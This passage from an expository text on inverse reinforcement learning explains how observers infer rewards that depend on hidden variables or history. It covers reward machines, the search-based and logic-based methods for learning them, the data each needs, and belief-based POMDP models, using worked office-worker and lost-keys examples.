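An observer who doesn't know which variable matters can add the recent past to the state, in the hope that it contains the missing information. A window memory defines the state as the last L recorded states. Hyde and Santos (2024), in *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, give the example of early Atari-playing agents, which took several successive frames as input. Ke and colleagues use a window in SWIRL because mice in perceptual decision tasks base new choices on earlier rewards, states and decisions as well as on what is in front of them.

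The number of states grows very fast with L. The mouse maze's 127 positions become 16,129 states at L = 2 and 127³, or about two million, at L = 3. Most of these sequences can't happen, since a mouse can't jump across the maze. If the maze has no loops, it has 126 passages, so at each step the mouse can only make one of 252 different moves or stay put in one of the 127 positions. A program that stored only possible sequences would avoid much of this growth, but it would still have fewer observations for each state as L grew.

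A window also leaves out anything that happened before it starts. Suppose the coffee machine is three steps from the junction and the observer has a map of 127 patches of floor. The window must contain four positions to show that the worker has come from the machine, which makes about 260 million states. If she stops to chat on the way back, four positions aren't enough. Recording whether she has the cup would give only 254 states and would work however long she talked. An automaton that records only the relevant event has the same advantage. The window is useful mainly for short-lived effects, such as an animal not wanting to stay at a water port it has just reached.

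### What a missing variable does to the inferred reward

IRL still produces a reward when the observer leaves out the relevant variable, and that reward can look reasonable. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Doctors always choose treatment A for patients with low blood pressure, who are 25% of the total, and treatment B for the rest, but the dataset doesn't include blood pressure. Under ordinary IRL, B appears to be the better treatment and a quarter of the doctors' choices appear to be mistakes. With the Boltzmann formula and a single decision per patient, B's estimated advantage is ln(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.1 times the noise scale. In fact, the doctors strongly prefer A for some patients and B for others, and the fit treats their response to blood pressure as noise.

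A variable that is never recorded differs from a gap in the record. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Missing Data* (Mai, Low and colleagues, 2019) deals with vehicles whose GPS signal drops out for part of a journey. The observer knows which variable is missing and when, and can compute the likelihood of the incomplete journey by solving systems of linear equations. Blood pressure, however, is missing at every step, and the observer may not know that the variable exists. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) treats this case as an extension of the basic problem, in which the method has to find the missing features as well as the reward.

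Benac and colleagues estimate how much missing information would be needed to make the experts' choices look optimal. Their method first fits one reward to all the trajectories, using only the recorded variables, and then freezes it. Next, it gives each trajectory its own adjustments, which raise or lower the reward for particular actions in particular regions of the recorded state. A penalty keeps the adjustments few and small, and their total size is the estimate of how much information is missing. If the shared reward weren't frozen, it could account for some of what the adjustments are supposed to measure.

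They first tried this on simulated agents in a square arena, with 500 trajectories for each task. The observer saw only positions, while a hidden bit determined whether the agent went left or right from the centre. Ordinary IRL predicted only 67.9% of actions in the centre, compared with 99.9% elsewhere, and the adjustments raised the centre figure to 99.6%. The average size of the adjustments was 1.2 in this task, 1.1 when one hidden bit controlled two successive choices, and 2.7 when each choice had its own bit. So the size roughly tracked the number of hidden bits rather than the number of choices they controlled.

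In a cancer-treatment simulator with 30 monthly decisions, the month alone was enough for ordinary IRL to match 87.9% of treatments. The adjustments needed to explain the rest shrank from 1.65 to 0.91 and then 0.54 as the observers revealed more of the patient's condition. The real data came from 1,684 intensive-care stays of patients with low blood pressure:

| Recorded variables | Actions matched by ordinary IRL | After adjustments | Size of adjustments |
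|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |
| Time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| All recorded variables | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |

The last column is the most informative. Adding variables that carry little information about treatment barely changed the amount missing, while adding the full set cut it by more than half. The jump to about 90% is less impressive because the method fits each stay's adjustments to the actions in that same stay. With 30 regions and four actions, it can adjust 120 numbers per stay, but a stay has only about 59 recorded decisions on average. The penalty pushes many of those numbers towards zero, but the result still measures fit, not how well the method would predict actions for new patients.

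Formally, the method gives every trajectory a somewhat different reward, and Benac and colleagues call the difference missing context because they assume that the doctors share a reward and act nearly optimally on it. The same adjustments could appear if two doctors had different priorities, or if one doctor's priorities changed at night. The size of the adjustments therefore measures how much context the observer would have to add if the fixed-reward account were true, but doesn't establish that the account is true.

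### Finding the variable

Hyde and Santos try to construct the missing variable rather than measure its size. They look for reward conflicts, where the same state, action and next state give different rewards. If the record contains only positions, an office that gives 1 on some arrivals and 0 on others is a conflict. Their method adds a hidden variable with two possible values and searches for a rule for changing it that removes every conflict. They call the moves that change the variable hidden triggers. In the coffee task, the trigger is stepping onto the coffee tile. If two values aren't enough, the method tries three, and so on. Once it finds rules that work, it chooses the one with the fewest triggers. The resulting reward is Markovian in the position and the hidden variable together.

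Earlier methods for learning such variables usually needed someone to supply a list of important events, such as "has reached the coffee machine". This one found them from the data in four office tasks. Delivering coffee took about 4 conflicting trajectories and 0.1 seconds of solving time, while visiting four rooms in order took about 44 trajectories and 12,000 seconds. The variable it finds depends partly on what the agent has tried. In a task that required both coffee and mail, the variable had 3.2 values on average, because the agent sometimes learned to collect the two in only one order and nothing in the data required representing the other.

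Intermediate rewards made the problem much faster to solve. In a simulated breakfast task, the solver needed about 4 seconds when cooking and eating had their own rewards, and about 1,100 seconds when the agent received the total reward only on leaving. On a harder version, the solver took 154 seconds with intermediate rewards, and without them it had found no stable solution after 100,000 seconds.

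The main obstacle to using the method on the office worker is that it requires a record of the rewards themselves, and someone watching her sees only her turns. The method also assumes that the rewards contain no noise. If she turns two different ways at the same junction, the conflict might call for a new variable, or one of the turns might be a slip. Hyde and Santos suggest that a similar approach could be useful in IRL, but their experiments don't test it.

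### Can't one always invent a variable?

One fixed reward can explain any behavior if the state can include enough. Benac and colleagues note that their hidden factor could match every action perfectly by encoding the whole sequence of actions. Similarly, an observer could claim that the worker turned right because she was in a right-turning mood, and that her mood is part of the state, but nothing she did could count against this claim.

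A fixed reward over a richer state is a testable explanation when the observer can measure or change the added state variable independently of the behaviour it is meant to explain. Thirst is such a variable. Keramati and Gutkin discuss experiments in which thirsty animals pecked a key for water, delivered by mouth or through a tube into the stomach. The animals stopped responding after the same total amount of water, whatever share experimenters delivered by each route. The experimenters could therefore change an animal's thirst without letting it drink.

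The same experiments also produced a result that conflicted with the theory. Animals that received water only through the tube never learned to peck for it, although it reduced their drive just as much. Keramati and Gutkin responded by basing the reward on the animal's estimate of how much a drink will reduce its drive, which it makes from taste and other sensations in the mouth. If the added state had been an invented mood, no experiment could have revealed this kind of conflict, because nobody could have changed the mood separately from the pecking.

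Their explanation of overeating is a more borderline case. They add a constant to the reward for very tasty food, which makes the simulated agent eat past its set point. If overeating were the only evidence for the constant, adding it would merely restate the problem. But there is some independent evidence, since drugs that block opioid receptors make people rate tasty food as less pleasant and make animals less willing to work for food.

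The office worker's variables are easier to test because someone can hand her a cup or postpone the meeting. A hospital can start recording a suspected variable, and if it is the right one, the adjustments needed for new patients should shrink. But if the observer infers fatigue or boredom only from the office worker's turns, it is equivalent to a hidden mode, and adding it to the state explains nothing more.

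Measuring the variable does not test the planning condition. Suppose thirst reliably sends a mouse to the water port, but the mouse never drinks extra before a long spell without water, even after going through many such spells. Thirst would then be a measurable cause of the change in its behaviour, but a switching model triggered by thirst would still describe the mouse better than a planner with one fixed reward.

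## How does a reward machine store the history that matters?

The worker's reward may also depend on what she has already done that morning. An observer can measure her thirst or check for a cup, but her earlier actions might leave no trace in her body or what she is holding. Adding her last few positions to the state helps only if the relevant event was recent. A reward machine instead keeps a single small variable, its node, which changes only when something relevant happens.

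Rewards for a course of events predate reward machines. In 1996 Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove wrote such rewards in temporal logic, a formal language for statements like "she has been to the coffee machine at some earlier time". Rens and Raskin (2020) explain in *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* that each formula has a value, and the reward for being in a state is the value of a formula that is true there. Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018, replacing the formulas with a diagram of nodes and arrows.

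### The office worker's reward machine

A reward machine has a finite set of nodes, a starting node, a set of labels and two rules. When the reward machine is in node u and reads label ℓ, δᵤ(u, ℓ) gives the next node and δᵣ(u, ℓ) gives the reward. A labelling function L assigns a label to each state of the MDP. In the office, the patch of floor by the coffee machine is labelled "coffee", the worker's chair is labelled "desk", and everywhere else is labelled "none".

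For coffee and then desk, two nodes are enough. The reward machine starts in node 0, where "coffee" moves it to node 1 and the other labels change nothing. In node 1, "desk" pays 1 and moves it back to node 0, and again the other labels change nothing. If the coffee machine is one step left of the junction and the desk one step right, her morning goes like this:

| Event | Label | Node before | Reward | Node after |
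|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives at the junction | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Turns left to the coffee machine | coffee | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Returns to the junction | none | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Turns right to her desk | desk | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If she went to her desk first, the label "desk" would come while the reward machine was still in node 0, and she would get no reward. If she stopped to chat on the way back with her coffee, the label "none" would repeat while she talked and the machine would stay in node 1. Because "desk" leads back to node 0, this reward machine describes someone who fetches another cup after each visit to her desk. For a worker who wants only one cup a morning, "desk" should lead to a third node where nothing gives a reward.

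### Planning over positions and nodes

To find out how the worker should behave, one combines the reward machine with the building. The result is called the product MDP. Its states are pairs (s, u) of a position and a node, and its transition probabilities are

P((s′, u′) | (s, u), a) = P(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise.

The reward for this step is δᵣ(u, L(s′)). Chance affects only where she ends up, and her new position determines the new node. With 127 patches of floor and two nodes, the product has 254 states, the same number as if the observer had recorded the cup.

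In the product of the environment and the reward machine, her two turns at the junction are choices in different states. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and we count only the first reward. In node 0, turning left is worth 0.9² = 0.81 because the reward comes on her third step. Turning right first delays the reward to the fifth step, so it is worth 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66. In node 1, turning right is worth 1 and turning left is worth 0.81.

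Rens and Raskin prove that any strategy has the same expected value in the product as in the original problem with the history-dependent reward. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that uses only the current state, so the worker can act optimally by tracking her position and the node, no matter how long the morning lasts.

This reasoning assumes that she plans over the combined states of the environment and the reward machine. A reward machine therefore describes an agent that anticipates changes in what earns reward, as does any fixed reward over a richer state.

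### Which histories can it track?

Rens and Raskin use the example of a treasure hunter. If she finds a map and then visits two jewellers, her rewards are 10, 60 and 0, because she sells the map to the first jeweller and has nothing left to sell to the second. If she finds the map, hires a guide, reaches the treasure and takes it to the second jeweller, her rewards are 10, 25, 90 and 35. Visiting the second jeweller therefore earns her 0 or 35, depending on what she did before.

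Two histories can share a node if everything that might happen next would bring the same rewards after both. Velasquez, Beckus and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Stochastic Reward Processes*, use a version of this test for tasks that an agent either completes or doesn't. They append the same endings to two histories and check whether any ending completes the task after one history but not the other. A finite machine is enough exactly when the histories fall into a finite number of groups whose members can share a node, which is a standard result in automata theory. So a reward machine can track whether something has happened, in what order several things happened, whether the worker has made an odd or even number of visits, or how many cups she has had up to some fixed limit.

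A reward machine has a finite number of nodes, so it can't keep an unlimited count. Suppose the worker gets a reward whenever she has washed as many cups as she has used. A reward machine with ten nodes can't track this, because there are eleven possible counts of dirty cups from 0 to 10, and at least two of them, say 3 and 7, must share a node. Washing three cups would then give the same rewards in both cases, although it should earn a reward only in the first. If the office owns only 20 cups, 21 nodes are enough, so in practice the problem is often just how many nodes the machine needs. Thirst is harder to store because it can take any value in a range, and the reward machine could represent it only in steps.

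Ordinary reward machines also can't represent random rewards. In a variant of the coffee task that Velasquez and colleagues study, the coffee machine has a 10% chance of producing weak coffee, which the office rejects, so the same labels lead to a reward of 1 on some days and 0 on others. Velasquez and colleagues allow the reward machine's next node to be random. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) also extends reward machines to random rewards that depend on history. The randomness may make no difference to someone who sees only behaviour. If the worker can't tell weak coffee from good and gets only one attempt, a fixed reward of 0.9 for every delivery gives her the same expected reward and the same best route.

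### Searching for a reward machine

Most methods for learning a reward machine require seeing the rewards. The method in *Learning Reward Machines* (2021) collects an agent's experience, fits a reward machine to it, and refits it when the agent meets an event the machine had ruled out. Rens and Raskin use L*, a classic algorithm that learns from answers to questions about what rewards a given sequence of events would produce and whether a proposed machine is correct. The agent can answer these questions approximately by trying out sequences and starting over, but someone who only watches the worker can't.

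Topper and colleagues use only the agent's behaviour to search for the reward machine that best explains it. For each action, their record contains the position and all the labels so far. They run the labels through a candidate reward machine to find the node at each step, which turns the record into ordinary state-action pairs in a product MDP. They compute Q and use the Boltzmann formula to get the probability of the recorded actions, then multiply this by the candidate's prior probability to get its score. The prior favours candidates in which labels give no reward and leave the node unchanged, since most events in most tasks don't matter.

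Searching for the right reward machine is difficult because there are so many candidates. With two nodes, three labels and possible rewards of 0 and 1, each combination of node and label has two possible next nodes and two possible rewards, which makes 4⁶ = 4,096 reward machines. With three nodes there are 6⁹, or about 10 million, and with four there are 8¹², or about 69 billion. Topper and colleagues therefore use simulated annealing, which starts from a random candidate and repeatedly proposes a changed version. It always accepts an improvement. To avoid getting stuck, it also sometimes accepts a worse candidate, but less often as the search goes on. They first tried changing one entry at a time, but escaping a poor solution often required several changes at once. In the final version, each proposal changes about half the entries at the start of the search and only one or two at the end.

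They tested the method in three gridworlds. In the first, the agent has to reach a recharging station while avoiding lava and water, and if it gets wet it must dry off with a towel before recharging. In the second, it brings coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The third has two coffee machines, and delivering weak coffee from one pays 1 while delivering strong coffee from the other pays 2. After inferring a reward machine, they trained a new agent on it and compared its average true reward with that of the agent they had watched:

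| Gridworld | Nodes | Recorded runs | Candidates sampled | Reward of watched agent | Reward of new agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recharging | 3 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Coffee | 3 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Two coffee machines | 4 | 300 | 10,000 | 1.37 | 2.0 |

The new agent can do better because the watched agent made random errors, while the new one fully optimised the inferred reward. This is a good result if the aim is to imitate the task, but it doesn't show that the inferred reward machine was correct. In the last gridworld, a reward machine that gave no reward for weak coffee would also lead an agent to fetch strong coffee every time and earn 2.0.

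The method also requires the observer to know the number of nodes and the set of possible reward values in advance. In the office, the observer would have to know that the worker's morning has exactly two stages before starting to look for them. Topper and colleagues suggest that a search could change the number of nodes as it goes, but they haven't tested this.

### Ruling reward machines out

*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) instead eliminates candidates by logic. The agent's action probabilities depend only on the state of the product, which consists of its position and the current node. So if two label histories lead to different action probabilities in the same position, they must end in different nodes.

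Each such pair of histories constrains the arrows of the reward machine. The researchers write these constraints as a satisfiability problem, in which a program called a solver looks for yes-or-no values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. Each possible arrow has one yes-or-no variable, and further conditions require each node to have exactly one arrow for each label. The search starts with one node and adds another whenever the solver finds no solution, so it returns a reward machine with as few nodes as possible.

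One can solve the worker's case by hand. The researchers often add the condition that a label that leads into a node can't also lead out of it, which suits tasks where it doesn't matter how long the agent stays in one place. With two nodes, each label must then either leave the current node unchanged, always lead to node 0, or always lead to node 1. Three labels give 3³ = 27 possible structures.

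At the junction, the worker turns left when the history is "none" and right when it is "none, coffee, none", so these histories must end in different nodes. If "none" always led to the same node, both would end there, so "none" must leave the node unchanged. "Coffee" must therefore lead from node 0 to node 1. Only three structures remain, and they differ in what "desk" does. Now suppose she leaves her desk for another cup and turns left at the junction again. The history "none, coffee, none, desk, none" can't end in the same node as "none, coffee, none", so "desk" must lead back to node 0. These two comparisons rule out 26 of the 27 structures, leaving the one in the table of her morning.

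Once the structure is known, finding the rewards is an ordinary IRL problem on the product, except that the reward must depend only on the node and the label. As usual in IRL, several rewards may fit. Shehab and colleagues call two reward machines policy-equivalent, for a given building and labelling, if their optimal policies give the same action probabilities for every position and every label history that can occur there. Behaviour can identify a reward machine only up to this equivalence.

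Some policy-equivalent reward machines differ only in the names of their nodes, but others suggest quite different motives. Consider a reward machine with the worker's two nodes that gives her a reward of 0.9 when she reaches the coffee machine, −0.1 for every later step until she reaches her desk, and 0 for reaching the desk. With γ = 0.9, she would behave exactly as she does when the reward at the desk is 1. Under either set of rewards, for example, turning right at once in node 1 is worth 0.19 more than going back to the coffee machine first. An observer could say that she likes delivering coffee to her desk, or that she likes getting coffee and dislikes carrying it around.

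Shehab and colleagues know of no earlier method that solves this problem without seeing the rewards or the nodes. Topper and colleagues' search also needs neither, but it isn't guaranteed to find a policy-equivalent reward machine.

### How many visits are enough?

The elimination rule requires knowing that two sets of action probabilities differ, but an observer has only observed action frequencies. In a finite record, the frequencies after two histories will nearly always differ a little, even when both histories lead to the same node. Treating each difference as real would force the solver to add nodes that the task doesn't need.

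Shehab and colleagues therefore test each pair. Add up the absolute differences between the two sets of estimated action probabilities, and call the total the gap. For example, if the agent chooses its four actions with frequencies 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 after one history and 0.2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 after another, the gap is 0.6. If the true probabilities were the same, then at least one of these estimates would have to be off by half the gap or more, here ε = 0.3. A standard inequality limits how likely this is. For A actions, and n and n′ visits after the two histories, the probability is at most

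(2^A − 2) × (exp(−nε²/2) + exp(−n′ε²/2))

With four actions and 200 visits after each history, this is 14 × 2 × exp(−9), or about 0.0035. With 300 visits it falls to about 0.00004. With 100 visits it is 0.31, so the same gap would be weak evidence.

The worker's turns at the junction are much easier to tell apart. If left and right are her only options and she takes the appropriate one 95% of the time, the gap is 1.8, and 20 visits after each history reduce the bound to 0.0012. A month of mornings is enough for her, but someone whose history changed her choices only slightly would need longer, because a gap half as large requires four times as many visits.

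An observer who compares thousands of pairs will still accept some false differences. To handle these, Shehab and colleagues can use a version of the solver that satisfies as many constraints as possible without requiring all of them.

They tried this on a simulated robot that stacks three coloured blocks into three arrangements in a set order. Using trajectories of 20 steps and an error threshold of 5%, they counted how many structures remained:

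| Trajectories | Accepted differences | Structures left |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 84 | 24 |
| 3,000 | 226 | 12 |
| 5,000 | 304 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 1,965 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 6,242 | 2 |

The last two structures are both the true one, with its nodes named differently. With 5,000 trajectories, only one real alternative remained. It differed from the true structure by a single arrow, which would undo the robot's progress if the robot saw the first arrangement again after the second. Ruling it out took up to 200 times as much data. A robot in simulation can collect that much data, but very few people or animals will ever repeat a task a million times.

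### How long must the histories be?

More visits don't help if the recorded histories are too short. If the record always stops at the fourth coffee, a worker whose behaviour changes after her fifth looks the same as one whose behaviour doesn't. Shehab and colleagues prove that an observer never needs histories longer than |S|u², where |S| is the number of positions and u is an upper limit on the number of nodes. The observer has to supply u.

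The proof compares the true reward machine with a candidate by running both on the same history. Each step combines a position, a node of the true machine and a node of the candidate. With |S| positions and at most u nodes in each machine, there are at most |S|u² combinations, so a history with more steps than that must repeat one. Cutting out everything between the repeats gives a shorter history that ends in the same combination, and repeating the cut brings the length down to at most |S|u². So if some pair of long histories proves a candidate wrong, a pair within this limit does too.

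For the office, with 127 patches of floor and two nodes, the limit is 508 steps. In practice, much shorter histories are usually enough. One test task, patrolling four rooms in order on a 4 by 4 grid, has a limit of 16 × 4² = 256, but histories of length 6 were enough to recover the true structure. The solver took less than a second when it could assume that time spent in a room didn't matter. A version with hallways between the rooms used histories of length 9. Its grid was smaller, with nine squares, but the agent had to pass through more labels to get from one stage to the next, so the layout of a building affects how long a history an observer needs to see.

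### Learning the labels as well

So far the observer has known which places have special labels. This is a big hint, because someone who labels the coffee machine and the desk has already guessed what matters to the worker. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) removes this assumption. The solver now chooses a label for each position as well as the arrows between nodes. The rule about different behaviour now applies to histories of positions, and the same limit of |S|u² holds.

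In one test, a robot in a warehouse on a 4 by 4 grid had to repeatedly visit a pickup point and then a drop-off point while avoiding a danger zone. From histories of length 9, the method correctly gave each of these three places its own label and all the other squares one shared label. It also recovered the patrol task without being told where the rooms were.

This requires an enormous number of comparisons, since there are far more histories of positions than of labels. The patrol task at length 9 had about 414 million pairs of histories with different behaviour, which took up nearly 25 gigabytes. To reduce this number, the researchers choose which histories to examine. They start with all the structures that fit a set of short histories, then look for a pair of longer histories that about half of these structures send to the same node and half to different nodes. If the agent behaves differently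 after the two histories, the structures that send both to the same node are wrong.

This targeted method started with 1,152 candidates for the patrol task and found the true structure in 29 of 30 trials by length 13. Choosing pairs at random left an average of 378 candidates. The targeted method needed about 0.15 gigabytes for the pairs and took about an hour in total, half as long as the exhaustive search.

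To do the same in the office, the observer would have to get the worker to follow particular routes and watch what she did next, repeating this often enough to estimate her action probabilities. A colleague might be able to do this a few times by asking for favours. Shehab and colleagues describe the work as a foundation rather than a finished practical method, and their experiments assume that the observer knows the action probabilities exactly.

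### A success and a failure in the same node

If an agent behaves differently after two histories, those histories must end in different nodes. They can also end in different nodes when the agent behaves the same after both, as in one clear example from the 2025 experiments.

The robot has to stack blocks in arrangement a and then b without passing through a third arrangement, d, which is a trap. If it succeeds, it gets a reward of 1 at every step forever. If it passes through d, it gets 0.2 once and then nothing forever. The true reward machine has four nodes, including one for success and another for the trap. Once the robot reaches either of these two nodes, nothing it does can change its rewards, so it chooses its actions completely at random in both cases.

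When the researchers allowed four nodes, the solver found more than 1,000 structures that fitted, but with three nodes it found only one, apart from renaming. That structure puts success and the trap in the same node, so a history the robot was trying to bring about and one it was trying to avoid count as the same stage of the task.

The merged reward machine still gets the robot's choices right, because it can represent the preference for b over d before the last step by giving a much larger reward for reaching b. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 10, so the reward for reaching b should be 9.8 higher than the reward for reaching d. But the merged machine no longer distinguishes between the two situations afterwards. Similarly, if the worker spends the rest of the morning typing at her desk whether or not the coffee machine was broken, her behaviour there gives an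 observer no reason to distinguish a good morning from a disappointing one.

More data may not fix this. In a version of the task with simulated recordings, a million trajectories still didn't rule out an alternative structure in which passing through the trap had no lasting effect. The comparison that would have ruled it out required a sequence that the robot could produce but rarely did, because it acted at random after the trap.

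### A switching agent can produce a reward machine too

In another experiment, a simulated robot arm with a shoulder and an elbow had to reach three poses in order. The researchers trained an agent by reinforcement learning to reach a target, then switched the target to produce the sequence. This was a non-anticipating switching agent, meaning that it didn't plan for later poses while it moved towards the current one. The method still recovered reward-machine structures from its behaviour.

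This makes sense because the elimination rule assumes that the agent's action probabilities depend on position and node, but not that its actions are optimal. An agent that switches modes when the arm reaches a pose satisfies this assumption as well as one that plans a sequence of stages. So a structure with a node for each stage is evidence that events change the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent has one fixed reward and plans ahead.

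The observer needs to assume that the agent acts optimally only when fitting rewards to the nodes, but a wrong assumption there can go unnoticed. In the building with two coffee machines, the non-anticipating worker values coffee and sitting down equally, but she goes to the near machine even though the far one is much closer to her desk. The elimination rule would give her the usual two nodes. An observer who then assumed that she planned the whole round would have to explain why she accepted such a long walk to her desk. For a planner, the near machine is better only if coffee is worth more than about twice as much as sitting down. The fitted rewards could therefore match her behaviour perfectly while leading the observer to conclude that she values coffee far more than she does.

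A node also doesn't have to record progress through a task. Shehab and colleagues distinguish two reasons an agent might need memory: to track its progress, and to infer facts about the world that it can't see directly. Their method is meant to uncover memory of progress, but a worker looking for the morning paper would also turn left, find no paper by the coffee machine, and turn right. If this happened every day, the elimination rule would give her the same two nodes, even though only her beliefs changed at the coffee machine.

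## Can beliefs, learning or attention change behaviour while the reward stays fixed?

A worker looking for the morning paper needs to remember where she has already looked, although what she wants never changes. An observer could mistake her search for a task with stages unless they distinguish two kinds of memory. Memory in the reward means that past events change what earns the agent a reward, while memory in the policy means that the agent uses past events only as evidence about things it can't see.

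### Memory in the policy

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Skill-Level Memory for Partially Observable Robotic Manipulation*, call a task "hidden-state-dependent" if two histories can lead to scenes that look the same but require different actions. They built 15 such tasks for a simulated robot arm. The best existing policy without dedicated memory succeeded in 42.9% of attempts, and their own policy, which has three kinds of memory, succeeded in 62.9%.

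Their definition covers both kinds of memory. In some tasks the robot must repeat an operation a set number of times. The scene doesn't show the count, but success depends on it, so the reward itself depends on history. In others the robot must remember something it saw earlier, such as the location of an object that is now covered. That location is a fact about the present, so a robot that could see through the cover wouldn't need to remember anything.

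This suggests a test, at least for an agent that acts well, which is to show it everything about the present and see whether its history still affects what it does. In a building with glass walls, the worker who has to visit the coffee machine before her desk would behave no differently, while the worker who wants the paper would walk straight to it.

### Looking for the keys

Suppose someone has lost her keys and thinks they are in room A with probability 0.6 and room B with probability 0.4. If she searches the right room, she finds them 80% of the time. Both rooms open off the same hall, where she starts and ends each search, and every search takes equally long, so she does best to try the more likely room each time. She searches A first and finds nothing.

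She could have failed because the keys are in A and she missed them, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, or because they are in B, which has a probability of 0.4. The new probability of A is therefore 0.12/(0.12 + 0.4) = 0.23, so she turns round and tries B. If she fails there too, the probability of B falls from 0.77 to 0.4 and that of A rises back to 0.6. She then tries A again, and she keeps alternating between the rooms until she finds the keys. An observer in the hall sees the same pattern as at the office junction, although her goal of finding her keys never changes.

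The standard model for such an agent is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which adds to an MDP a set of observations and the probability of each observation in each state. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, Choi and Kim (2011) give the general rule for updating beliefs. If b(s) is the agent's probability for state s, then after action a and observation z it becomes

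b′(s′) = O(s′, a, z) Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(z | b, a)

where O(s′, a, z) is the probability of observing z in state s′ after action a, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The keys stay where they are, so in their case the sum has only one term and the rule gives the calculation above.

Together, these probabilities are the agent's belief state. It contains everything in the history that helps her choose, so she can forget the individual searches and remember only the 0.23. The reward for an action is then the average reward over the states she thinks possible, Σ b(s) r(s, a). Formally, this is another fixed reward over a richer state, with beliefs in place of the cup. Unlike the cup, a belief is hidden from the observer, and it changes behaviour only because the agent is uncertain.

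### What the observer has to assume about her beliefs

Choi and Kim extend IRL to POMDPs by taking everything except the reward as given. The observer must know how the world changes, how likely each observation is in each state, and what the agent believed at the start. The observer also needs either the agent's full policy or a record of her actions and observations. Someone in the hall can see the key hunter come out empty-handed, but might not know that she glanced at the hook by the door.

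When the policy is known, Choi and Kim write it as a finite-state controller, a diagram of nodes and arrows much like a reward machine, except that each node specifies an action instead of giving rewards. The key hunter needs only two nodes, "search A" and "search B", and each failure moves her to the other one. To find rewards that would make a controller optimal, they compare it with versions that differ in a single step. An example with two nodes, two actions and two observations has 16 such versions, which a theorem about POMDPs reduces to 4 comparisons. Each comparison rules out some rewards, but infinitely many remain, as usual in IRL. Choi and Kim prefer one that makes the agent's policy much better than the alternatives while giving few states and actions any reward.

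An observer who is wrong about her beliefs can infer a false reward with no sign of the error. Suppose finding the keys is worth 10 to her in either room, but the observer wrongly assumes she started out thinking the keys were equally likely to be in either one. To explain why she tries A first, the observer might infer that finding the keys is worth 12 to her in A and 8 in B.

| Probability × value | Her own beliefs and rewards | The observer's version |
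|---|---|---|
| Room A, before any search | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.5 × 12 = 6 |
| Room B, before any search | 0.4 × 10 = 4 | 0.5 × 8 = 4 |
| Room A, after a failed search there | 0.23 × 10 = 2.3 | 0.17 × 12 = 2.0 |
| Room B, after a failed search in A | 0.77 × 10 = 7.7 | 0.83 × 8 = 6.7 |

The better room is the same in both columns and will stay so however long she searches, because each failure changes the ratio between the rooms by the same factor in both. The observer would conclude that she has a sentimental attachment to room A, and if she always picks the better room, watching more of the search will never reveal the mistake. Noisy choices would reveal it only slowly, since the gaps between the rooms are nearly the same size in both columns.

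Telling her where the keys are would reveal the error. Once she is certain, her starting beliefs no longer matter, and she should accept as long a detour to fetch the keys from B as from A. If the keys really were worth 12 in A and 8 in B, she would accept a longer detour for A. Telling her can also distinguish a change of belief from a change of reward. If someone calls out that the keys are in A after she has turned towards B, she should turn back if she still wants the keys, but carry on if her goal has switched to something else in B.

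### When the agent's picture of the world is wrong

Choi and Kim's method also assumes that the agent understands how the world works, but real agents often don't. The key hunter may think that her searches succeed 30% of the time when they actually succeed 80% of the time. One failed search of A then lowers her probability that the key is there only to 0.51, so she searches A again. An observer who assumes she knows the true figure would have to explain her return some other way, such as by a liking for the room.

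*Inverse rational control* infers an agent's model of the world along with its reward. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) applied the method to foraging, and *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) extended it to continuous movement. Kwon and colleagues describe their agents as "rational but not optimal" because the agents choose the best actions according to their own model of the world, which may be mistaken. The experimenter knows the parameters φ, which describe the actual world, and has to infer the parameters θ, which describe the agent's model of it and its subjective rewards.

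The method first trains one neural network to act well across a family of values of θ, which sets an agent's beliefs and rewards, so the network can represent many different agents. It then searches for the θ that best explains the recorded actions. The experimenter can't see what the agent perceived, because some of the noise is in the agent's own nervous system. The fitting procedure therefore samples many sequences of perceptions and beliefs that the agent might have had, finds the θ that makes them and the recorded actions most likely, and repeats. This is a version of the expectation-maximization used for hidden modes, applied to hidden beliefs instead.

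The method recovered the true parameters of simulated agents in a version of "catching fireflies", a navigation task that neuroscientists use with animals. This check is necessary, but the simulated agents belonged to the family the network had trained on, and a real animal may not. Even when a method estimates beliefs and rewards together, the data may not be enough to separate them. In the keys example, both columns of the table would fit the data almost equally well.

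In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated agents with several biases, including optimism about outcomes, an exaggerated sense of control over chance events, and short-sightedness. They then inferred the agents' rewards from their behaviour and checked the results against the true rewards. An observer who assumed that a biased agent was rational apart from random noise could end up with a worse estimate than one who ignored the behaviour and kept to the prior. An observer who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one who assumed noisy rationality.

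An observer who modelled the bias correctly could often learn more from a biased agent than from a perfectly rational one. In one driving example, a rational driver does the same thing whether or not she cares much about speed. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake on the wrong side if she cares about speed and stays in her lane if she doesn't, so the observer can infer her preference from whether she makes the mistake. The result held in small random environments, in a gridworld and in the driving simulation, though in every case the observer had been told what the bias was.

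### Someone who is still learning

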